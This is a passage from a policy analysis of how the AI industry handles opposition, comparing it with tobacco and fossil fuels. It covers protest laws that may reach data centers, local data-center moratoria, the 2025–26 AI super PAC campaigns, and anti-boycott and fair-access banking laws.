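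Louisiana police arrested pipeline opponents in 2018, the year the state's law passed, and opponents challenged the law in federal court. The arrests show that police were willing to use the law, but arrests don't always lead to charges or convictions. ICNL's tracker counts bills, not prosecutions, and nobody seems to publish a national total of people charged under these laws, so it is hard to say how often prosecutors use them.

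The usual legal objection is that the laws are too broad and vague. ICNL's *Critical Infrastructure Bills Targeting Protesters Through Extreme Penalties* (2019) argues that a law restricting speech must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and that most of these laws fail the test. The argument is strong against words like "impede" or "interfere", which could describe a march that holds up a delivery truck on a public road. It is weaker against a ban on climbing a marked fence, because the First Amendment doesn't normally protect protest on someone else's property.

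In 2019, before construction of the Keystone XL pipeline, South Dakota passed a law that let the state sue "riot boosters", including people who encouraged a riot without taking part. Opponents sued, and that October the state agreed not to enforce many of the provisions that could apply to peaceful protesters and their supporters. In 2020, it passed a law focused on trespass and tampering at listed facilities.

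Both sides expect the laws to deter people. Elly Page, a legal adviser at ICNL, said in a news article reposted by Portside that laws passed since 2017 "create a chilling effect and deter people from speaking out". The Center for Public Integrity describes an Oklahoman who was about to join a lawsuit over a different protest law and kept asking the lawyers whether she might be prosecuted. She was obviously afraid, but her questions were about the lawsuit, not about staying home, and one person's fear can't show how many others gave up.

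Measuring deterrence would require counting protests at pipeline sites before and after each law, in states with and without one, and adjusting for how much pipeline was being built. The count should separate trespass from lawful protest nearby. If only blockades fell, the law would be having the effect its supporters say they want. A fall in lawful rallies would be much better evidence for ICNL's claim. I don't know of a study that has done this.

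Liability for organizations may deter more than prison does, because a group can lose its budget over something its volunteers did. Ohio lets a company recover damages from an organization that "encouraged" a protester to damage the company's property, and Lawfare notes that the statute doesn't define "encouraged." A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a small charity to stay away from any protest that might lead to trespass or property damage.

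### Danger to the public

Supporters of these laws have a serious argument about safety. Someone who turns a valve on a gas pipeline or damages a substation can hurt people outside the dispute, and the repairs may cost little compared with the harm. Ordinary vandalism laws often set penalties by the value of the damage, so they can treat a very dangerous act as a minor one. Texas has a separate offense for damaging electricity facilities, *Tex. Penal Code Section 28.09*, which takes extended power outages into account.

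ICNL's *Analysis of US Anti-Protest Bills* correctly replies that states already prohibit violence and the destruction of property, but this doesn't show that the existing penalties are high enough. A better reply is that many of the laws punish conduct that doesn't endanger the public, such as painting a slogan on a pump. Sitting in front of a bulldozer at a construction site where no oil or gas is flowing yet doesn't endanger the public either, although the person sitting there may get hurt.

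Kentucky and Utah wrote laws that follow the safety argument much more closely. Kentucky's law removed a ban on impeding operations and instead penalizes tampering that makes them "harmful or dangerous". Utah's law applies to people who inhibit or impede a facility only if they cause widespread injury or damage. Either approach would punish sabotage severely but leave ordinary sit-ins to trespass law.

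Critical infrastructure laws are harder to justify on safety grounds for data centers. Some data centers support hospital records, emergency calls or power grid controls, and an outage could be dangerous. If protesters interrupted a center that only trained AI models, the company would lose time and money, but few other people would notice. A critical infrastructure list that included every data center would therefore cover many whose failure poses little risk to the public.

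### Laws that may already cover data centers

Louisiana's critical infrastructure law comes closest to naming data centers. Since 2024 its definition has included "wireline and wireless communications and data network facilities" and any site where one is under construction. A later amendment, Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 22*, refers to internet facilities and adds the fiber optics and other equipment connected to them. A prosecutor could argue that a data center is a data network facility because its computers are useless without a network. A defense lawyer could respond that the phrase covers equipment that carries data, not a building where computers process it. Courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, but few protesters would want to risk five years in prison by relying on that rule.

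An analysis of Florida's 2024 bill on the Florida Senate's website lists data centers among protected assets, along with networks and servers, if they are "essential to the reliable operations, monitoring, and security of any critical infrastructure". That condition would fit a center that controls a water system but would be hard to apply to one that trains chatbots.

Two other states have open-ended definitions. Indiana protects telecommunications and electricity facilities and anything "substantially similar". West Virginia's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* covers physical or virtual systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on, among other things, the state's economic security. A very large data center might qualify in a small economy, but its owner would have to show that it is vital even though the state managed without it until recently.

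Oklahoma's list of critical infrastructure omits data centers but includes substations, power plants and fiber-optic lines, and a big data center is likely to have at least one of these on its land. The law forbids entering "property containing" a listed facility. Read literally, it makes walking into a data center's parking lot a misdemeanor if there is a marked substation behind the building. The felony is harder to prove because the trespasser must intend to damage or impede the listed facility, and blocking a delivery of computers wouldn't impede the substation.

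North Carolina's law works similarly but carries far heavier penalties. People who willfully impede an energy facility, even one still under construction, could face more than 15 years in prison and a mandatory $250,000 fine. The law could matter more as states push data center companies to supply their own electricity, because a campus with its own gas plant has more legally protected equipment than one that draws all its power from the grid.

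No state bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to add data centers by name to lists of critical infrastructure, though one could easily have been missed among so many bills. Legislators have been expanding the lists to other facilities. Oklahoma's *House Bill 1331* (2025) proposed adding prisons and county property, and Louisiana's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) added oil fields, drinking water systems and sewer plants. A 2025 bill in Congress would punish disrupting gas pipeline construction with up to 20 years in prison, but it doesn't cover data centers.

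### Opposition through zoning and elections

An amendment adding data centers to these lists would be simple to draft, but it would do little about the opposition they now face, because people can vote and speak at county meetings without trespassing. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers by August 2026, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent measure.

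In April 2026, supervisors in Imperial County, California, cleared the way for a million-square-foot data center by letting the developer combine several parcels of land. Residents objected, and in June the supervisors declared a 45-day moratorium, according to KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026). The developer, Sebastian Rucci, said he would ask a court to suspend the moratorium. Longer sentences for trespass would not have helped him, because the obstacle was a vote by elected officials.

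In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers, doing so for one year. A bill its legislators passed in June defined "large" as a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. She had sought an exemption for a smaller project already underway, so her veto doesn't show that she opposed the idea of a pause.

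Resistance to data centers extends to Republican states, which makes a pipeline-style law less likely. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted new grid connections for data centers until regulators completed an audit, according to McGuireWoods (2026). MeriTalk SLG's *Oklahoma Considers Moratorium on New AI Data Centers* reported that a Republican state senator proposed a three-year ban on new data centers. Oklahoma legislators protected pipelines from protesters who seemed to come largely from outside the state's political majority, but with data centers, the people complaining about water and electricity bills may be the legislators' own voters. Only 33 percent of Americans supported rapid development of AI data centers in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

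So far, officials have mostly addressed the complaints about data centers rather than penalizing protest. California enacted two laws in September 2026 to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The US Senate passed a bill with a similar aim by 62 to 33 that November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Lower electricity bills could weaken the opposition more than any penalty for trespass, though they wouldn't satisfy people who object to the noise or to AI itself.

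Preemption would help a company override local opposition more than protest laws would. Tobacco companies benefited from it when states barred cities from restricting smoking. But if a state took away counties' power to refuse data centers, some opponents might go from objecting at hearings to protesting at construction sites, where protest laws would become relevant.

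## The AI industry's political campaign of 2025 and 2026

Opponents of data centers can win at county meetings, but state and federal legislators write most of the rules for AI itself. Since August 2025, AI investors and executives have spent tens of millions of dollars through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation and a single national standard. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules. Leading the Future's main target, a New York legislator, lost his primary. The network then stayed out of most close races, and the campaign it spent the most on in the general election failed.

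### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future's launch backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The strategists who run it are Josh Vlasto, who has worked for leading Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

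The network has two super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for preempting them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026). A nonprofit is useful because it doesn't have to name its donors and can still praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI if it avoids phrases such as "vote for", according to NOTUS (2026).

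Four donors gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that the main committee reported raising in 2025. Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each. The whole network claimed to have raised $125 million, but its super PACs' filings account for only about $51 million. The rest was probably either in groups that don't disclose their donors or pledged but not yet given.

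Some of the spending is also hard to trace. The network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto is also its spokesman. The strategy is to help friendly candidates in both parties and to raise so much money that legislators fear becoming a target. If it works, a legislator may drop a bill before the super PAC has spent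 anything against him.

The advertisements rarely mention the industry. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes a Leading the Future ad that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "Trump conservative" and alluded to the industry only with the phrase "promoting American technology investment". This approach resembles the Tobacco Institute's advice to move the argument away from health, though anyone who looks up Leading the Future can find out its purpose.

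The network seems to have been a response to regulation rather than exclusion. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected it in July 2025, and Leading the Future appeared the next month. Its leaders complained of "a patchwork of regulation". Other industries were also spending on elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $294 million of spending on the 2026 elections to crypto, AI, other large technology companies and online betting.

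### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The two groups have similar structures. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* describes a nonprofit, Public First Action, tied to three super PACs: one bipartisan, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values PAC).

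Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. That condition may make little practical difference, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's other work, more of the other donors' money can go to elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

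Public First also has millions of dollars from undisclosed donors, and its super PACs are no more candid in their ads. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that both networks paid for ads so generic that they could have come from anyone. One praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma".

Meta set up its own committees for state elections. It planned to spend $65 million through two of them, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates" (2026).

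### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state safety law for the most advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Using federal filings, Sledge counted slightly less, $21.3 million for both networks combined. Bores finished second in the Democratic primary in June 2026.

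This was a mixed victory for Leading the Future. The industry's opponents lost a prominent spokesman, but the winner, Micah Lasher, agreed with him on much of what the network disliked. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the small nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is hardly neutral, and Public First's $15 million could account for much of the rise. Both networks spent so much that the result is weak evidence of what either achieved by itself.

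If the purpose was to frighten other legislators, there was little early evidence of success. On the same day, Utah Republicans nominated or elected Doug Fiefia to the state Senate after he defied White House pressure over an AI transparency bill. Fortune (2026) reported that La Shawn Ford, an Illinois legislator who had supported AI and crypto regulation, won a congressional primary in March. These two wins don't show that nobody backed down, since a legislator who quietly drops a bill doesn't make the news.

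Leading the Future lost some support because of the race. Brockman abandoned a planned gift of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. Fundraising had already slowed. The main committee raised about $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its total since launch was $75.98 million by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), a less reliable source that cites federal records. If both figures are right, the committee raised less than $1 million between April and mid-October, though donors may have given to other parts of the network.

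### Retreat from close races

By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct campaign spending into contested general election races. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million across its network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

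Sledge's sources attribute the retreat to AI's unpopularity. That is plausible for Leading the Future, because a candidate in a close race might lose votes by accepting its help. It is less plausible for Public First, because voters tend to agree with its position, yet *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that it retreated too. A more ordinary explanation for both is that an outside group gets more for its money in primaries, where fewer people vote, many voters don't know the candidates, and the parties spend much less. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Leading the Future gave roughly this reason itself.

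The main exception was South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham was unexpectedly at risk of losing in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million to support her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

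These defeats came in a bad year for Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Public First also backed Republicans who lost. The $4.8 million spent in support of Graham wasn't enough to save her, but her defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurt her.

### Spending totals and win rates

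The published totals look contradictory because they measure different things.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
| More than $63 million | Public First's own count | Public First's spending on the midterms |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests |
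| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks, primaries only |
| $52.2 million | Libnanews | Money leaving Leading the Future's main committee by mid-October, including $47 million passed to other committees |

The two networks' totals add up to about $117 million, more than the $79 million that Tech Influence Watch counted. The tracker covers only super PAC spending on seats in Congress, so it leaves out state races and most of what the nonprofits did. Adding the main committee's transfers to the ads that other committees bought with them would count the same money twice.

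Filings alone can also give the wrong impression of which side has more money. At the end of June, Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million and Public First's had about $494,000, yet by its own count Public First ultimately spent more. Much of its money was in the nonprofit, which doesn't file the same reports.

Both networks were small compared with the biggest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. AI executives and investors also gave outside these networks. Miller and colleagues put the Brockmans' total at $50 million and that of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, mainly for Republicans.

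Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit reported the figures, with a couple of races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, and 10 (59 percent) won. These win rates are almost no evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates who were going to win anyway.

Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. If its ads don't change a single vote, it should still expect about 43 wins out of 48. The numbers are invented, but they show how a committee could match Leading the Future's record without influencing any election.

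A fairer test would compare the results with forecasts made before the spending began. *Election results*, from Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, partly does this by separating races that forecasters rated as close from those in which the money backed a likely winner. But Citation Needed's *Elections* explains that the tracker's "goal achieved" label means only that the preferred candidate won. Researchers would also have to adjust for the national swing, which hurt Republicans in close races regardless of who paid for their ads.

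Spending on candidates in safe seats may still bring influence. A grateful legislator might take a lobbyist's call, and a few such legislators can slow a bill down. But the spending doesn't guarantee support. The network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules. Public First had also run ads for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The votes that Leading the Future's beneficiaries cast in the new Congress will be much better evidence of its influence than their election results.

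### What voters said about AI

By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. In exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent considered AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

The 56 percent figure needs some caution because people often tell pollsters that an issue mattered even if they would have voted the same way without it. The question also combined AI with data centers, and someone who is angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on AI safety. Voters took the anti-data-center side in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is firmer evidence because these were real decisions. However, the measures probably reached the ballot in places where opposition was already strong.

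Public support for AI regulation was high before the industry spent most of its campaign money. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Leading the Future therefore began its campaign with most of the public against its position. Fairshake faced less public opposition because few voters had strong views about crypto.

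Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to worry more about angering voters over AI than about the industry's money, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. He works for a progressive group and would like this to be true. But if legislators come to see voters as the bigger threat, the Fairshake strategy will stop working on AI, because it depends on fear of the super PAC.

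### Agreement or delay

The companies accepted some regulation, at least in principle, while their executives and investors fought over elections. Anthropic supports state laws in New York and California. OpenAI wants only federal rules, but it said it hadn't opposed California's SB 53. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On September 29 both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated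 Press described the accord, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court, as an agreement to "self-police".

It is reasonable to think some of this is sincere. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for laws that would bind Anthropic, which costs much more than signing a statement. A company that worries about an accident at a competitor also has a direct interest in rules that cover everyone. Anthropic might gain commercially if strict rules were harder on its rivals, but a company can want a rule both for commercial gain and out of concern about accidents.

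The case that the industry is delaying looks stronger for Leading the Future. It says it wants a national framework, and after Bores lost, Vlasto promised to support candidates who favored one with "strong and smart guardrails". NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass "without 60 votes in the Senate". The order of legislation therefore matters, because if Congress first overrode the states and then couldn't agree on strict federal rules, companies would face very few rules. A supporter of national rules who didn't want delay could agree to leave state laws in force until comparable federal ones took effect.

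The White House accord fits either reading. Audits might reveal real problems, and a company that has publicly promised them will find it awkward to refuse. But the accord doesn't automatically trigger binding rules if the audits go badly, a provision that could have tested the tobacco industry's accommodation offer. The accord came five weeks before an election in which many candidates were campaigning against the industry. Companies that expected stricter laws would have had good reason to sign it whether or not they meant to keep it.

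### The AI industry compared with tobacco and fossil fuels

The table covers the seven kinds of response up to November 2026. An entry under "not known to have happened" may reflect only a lack of public records.

| Response | Tobacco and fossil fuels | AI industry | Evidence on AI | Not known to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing those who exclude | Anti-boycott laws, restricted lists | Nothing comparable | None | A law that penalizes banks or investors for avoiding AI companies |
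| Copying laws across states | Model bills on energy boycotts | ALEC's Right to Compute Act, enacted in Montana | Good for the text, poor for who wanted it | Internal records of AI companies drafting it |
| Simulating public support | National Smokers Alliance, Get Government Off Our Back | Generic ads, a nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Good for the super PACs, poor for the nonprofit | A paid membership group posing as a spontaneous movement |
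| Offering a compromise | Accommodation, a voluntary tobacco code | Outside evaluators, the White House accord | Good for the promises, poor for the motives | Private plans to use the promises for delay |
| Suing critics | Energy Transfer's suit against Greenpeace | OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits | Good, though mostly from the recipients | A suit for damages against campaigners |
| Criminalizing protest | Pipeline protest laws | Existing laws that may cover some data centers | Good for the laws, none for an industry role | An industry-backed bill written for data centers |
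| Spending on elections | Campaign donations, ballot measures | Leading the Future, Meta's committees | Good for super PACs, incomplete for nonprofits | Proof that the money changed a vote in Congress |

The AI industry has been most active in elections, and it has publicly offered to compromise. It has done much less to punish the people and institutions that oppose it. One would expect this of an industry that faces new regulation but can still raise money easily, and so has few lost lenders to win back.

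### AI companies fund opposing sides

Anthropic has given tens of millions of dollars to a group campaigning for stricter regulation of the AI industry than Anthropic's competitors want. No tobacco company did the equivalent, although tobacco companies sometimes disagreed about how to deal with critics, as they did over accommodation.

The disagreement also exists within the companies. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together gave more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Current and former OpenAI employees also helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a third group that two Democratic operatives launched in June to oppose Leading the Future. John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also donated to it. Oil company engineers have rarely funded campaigns against their own company president's political project, though they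 may privately worry about the climate.

Fairshake was frightening partly because nobody with comparable money would defend its targets, but a legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill can now hope for help from Public First, as Bores got. More money may even be spent for the legislator than against them. Employees also have unusual leverage, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Objections inside OpenAI apparently cost Leading the Future $25 million, half as much as it raised in all of 2025.

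Still, the two networks disagree about less than their opposing ads suggest. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money. They are fighting over which rules should govern AI development, and neither represents voters who want fewer data centers or a halt to more powerful models. Anthropic needs electricity, chips and investors as much as OpenAI does. A bill that made all AI companies harder to finance could put the two networks on the same side, even if they still disagreed about safety law.

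Critics have another reason for caution, because some of the money may reflect commercial rivalry as well as conviction. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was paying too little attention to safety, and the two companies now compete for the same customers. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. The two sides had then fought each other directly only in the Bores primary, so there was very little evidence to judge them by.

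### Leaders who affirm the gravest risks

The tobacco industry avoided arguing about health because it decided it could not win, but several AI leaders have publicly acknowledged the risks of AI. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the anger at tobacco companies came from the difference between what they knew and what they told smokers. An AI company that has warned of disaster for years is less vulnerable to that charge, because campaigners can't expose what it has already announced. It could still be caught hiding something narrower, such as a test result or an incident, and its earlier warnings would then make the concealment look worse.

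The warnings also let opponents use the industry's own words, without needing a leaked memo or an independent scientist, which tobacco campaigners could never do. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won reelection easily, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that AI risks human extinction. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how people would react to systems "no one asked for" that might "maybe kill us all".

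It isn't clear whether such candor increases stigma or limits it. Voters might trust a company more for admitting the danger, or might ask why it is building the technology at all. Some people also suspect that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Surveys that only measure whether people think AI will do more harm than good can't separate these reactions. A better survey would show one group a warning from an AI executive and another group the same warning from an independent scientist, then compare how the two groups felt about the companies.

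Leading the Future planned to run election ads about economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. A voter who heard only those ads would have learned nothing about the dangers that some of the industry's own leaders consider most serious. The group's leaders describe people who want to slow AI down as "a vast force" to be countered. OpenAI's Brockman was one of the group's largest donors while Altman, who runs OpenAI, was publicly agreeing that the industry should control its pace. The two men may disagree, and OpenAI says it is independent of the group.

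## How anti-boycott laws could be extended to protect AI companies

No state law or bill appears to name AI developers or data centers as an industry that other firms may not boycott. But Florida already forbids banks from refusing to serve a whole line of business without a numerical measure of its risk, and a 2025 federal order is nearly as broad, so an AI company whose bank dropped it because of a delegitimization campaign might not need a new law. There is little sign that banks are dropping AI companies, and the most serious refusal to do business with one has come from the US Defense Department.

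### Boycott laws for several industries

The first anti-boycott laws protected fossil fuels and guns, but later ones cover more industries. Utah's Senate Bill 97 added timber, mining and agriculture, according to The Bond Buyer's *Utah Legislature passes expansive anti-boycott bill*. Idaho's 2024 law also protects hydroelectric and nuclear power, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *SB 1291* (2024). American banks were not known for boycotting hydroelectric power, so legislators apparently don't need much proof of a boycott before they protect an industry.

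Alabama Legislature's *SB261* (2023) comes closest to covering AI companies. A firm with at least 10 full-time employees that wants a public contract worth $15,000 or more must promise not to engage in "economic boycotts". The law lists fossil fuels, timber, mining, agriculture and firearms, but it also protects a company in any industry if another firm refuses to deal with it solely because it won't meet certain environmental or corporate governance standards. A supplier that dropped an AI company over its data centers' emissions could therefore be boycotting it under the law, though a supplier that did so because it feared the company's models would not be.

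The Alabama law would do little about finance in either case, because it exempts contracts for public debt, banking, investment and insurance.

Texas's SB 13 already protects one part of the AI industry's supply chain, gas power. A bank that refused to finance a gas plant for a data center could count as a boycotter under the law if it refused on climate grounds, but not if it refused because of what the data center would be used for.

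### Fair access rules

Fair access laws, which limit banks' reasons for refusing customers, are more useful to an AI company than anti-boycott laws because they don't depend on a list of industries. Under Florida's law (Florida Senate, *2024 Florida Statutes*, 2024), a bank may not refuse a customer because of any factor that isn't "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based", including one related to the customer's business sector. A bank that turned away AI developers for fear of an accident would need figures showing that the developers were bad risks.

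Florida banks must certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they comply with the state's fair access requirements. A customer has 30 days to complain, and the state then investigates. Only the state can enforce the law, so an AI company would depend on officials to take up its case. A 2024 amendment appears to extend these duties to banks chartered outside Florida, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses State Requirements of Fair Access to Financial Services* (2024).

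The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2100* copies Florida's clause on business sectors, but it applies only to institutions with more than $100 billion in assets and leaves out loans. It would help an AI company keep its checking account but not get a loan to build a data center. Unlike Florida's law, it requires a bank that rejects a customer to explain why in writing within 30 days of a request, and to say whether the customer's dealings with a particular industry were part of the reason. These letters would be good evidence of exclusion if banks began to shun AI companies.

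President Trump's order on banking, *Executive Order 14331* (2025), covers loans. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" to include refusing customers because of lawful business activities that the bank "disfavors for political reasons". The order doesn't explain what makes a reason political. A bank that refused an AI company because it feared AI could cause a disaster would deny that its reason was political, but a regulator who favored the industry might disagree.

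The order tells regulators to look for such policies and penalize banks where existing law allows, but it gives rejected customers no right to sue. A rule that two federal banking regulators issued in April 2026 stops examiners from criticizing a bank over its reputation but does not require banks to serve anyone, according to Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026).

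| Law or order | Does it cover an AI company as written? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama boycott law | Only if the refusal concerns emissions, governance or similar standards | Exempts financial and insurance contracts |
| Idaho boycott law | Not for being an AI company | AI isn't a listed industry |
| Florida fair access law | Yes | Only the state can enforce it |
| Tennessee fair access law | Yes, at the largest banks | Leaves out loans |
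| Federal order of 2025 | Yes, if the bank's reasons are political | Gives the company no right to sue |

### How few institutions shun AI companies

The best evidence on which businesses large banks refuse to serve comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC reviewed the nine largest, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citibank (OCC, 2025). Its final report, published in October 2026, drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. The report named six kinds of business that banks had restricted: Arctic oil and gas, coal, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets (National Law Review, *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*).

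AI is not on the OCC's list. The OCC did not claim the list was complete, and it examined policies only up to September 2025. Still, an administration that wants to promote AI would have had strong reason to mention a bank that was avoiding the industry.

The OCC attributed the restrictions partly to activist campaigns, shareholder resolutions and pressure from officials, and thought banks had copied one another to avoid looking different from their peers. This fits the theory that campaigners can get many banks to exclude an industry by first persuading a few large ones. The OCC also found that banks had made exceptions for lucrative customers, while the restrictions affected smaller businesses more. If banks restricted services to AI companies, they might well keep the largest developers as customers and drop small data center companies.

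The OCC also thought that state fair access laws had probably prompted banks to loosen their policies. If so, these laws have had more effect on lending rules than the restricted lists can clearly be shown to have had. But the OCC was carrying out Trump's order against debanking, and that order also gave banks a strong reason to change.

Investors seem eager to finance AI. At a Texas event in September, BlackRock's head of corporate affairs called the data center boom a "generational" opportunity and cited an estimate that investment in it could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, Bernd reports. New York's July order pausing large data centers didn't affect the loans and bonds already financing construction, according to *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets* (Pape, 2026). Public examples of banks or university endowments that avoid frontier AI companies on principle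 are hard to find.

Most refusals that make the news are local. In Oklahoma, the volunteer fire department in Rock turned down $250,000 from Google, according to S&P Global. Neither the department nor the counties that have blocked data centers are lenders, so a state could not put them on a restricted list. Local opposition may still make borrowing more expensive, because public opinion is becoming central to how investors value a project (S&P Global, 2026). A lender that charges more for a site because voters may block it has an ordinary business purpose, so an anti-boycott law would not help the developer.

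Insurance needs separate treatment because an insurer that "excludes" AI liability typically keeps the customer but won't pay for one kind of loss. It might apply the same clause to a hospital that uses a chatbot and to the company that built the chatbot. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, which is a good reason for caution even if they have no moral objection to AI. The clause could still hurt AI companies, since they would have to pay more damages themselves and their customers might hesitate to use their products.

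### The Texas definition with AI developers in it

A legislator could protect the AI industry by replacing "energy company" in the Texas definition with "AI developer". The law would then penalize any action that lacks an ordinary business purpose and is intended to harm a company or limit business with it because the company develops AI and has not pledged to exceed legally required safety standards.

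That last condition makes little sense for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If no law required them to, a literal reading would leave both unprotected while protecting a competitor that had promised nothing. The legislator would have to delete the condition. She would also have to delete the Texas law's reference to *using* the product, since otherwise nearly every business with a chatbot would count as an AI developer.

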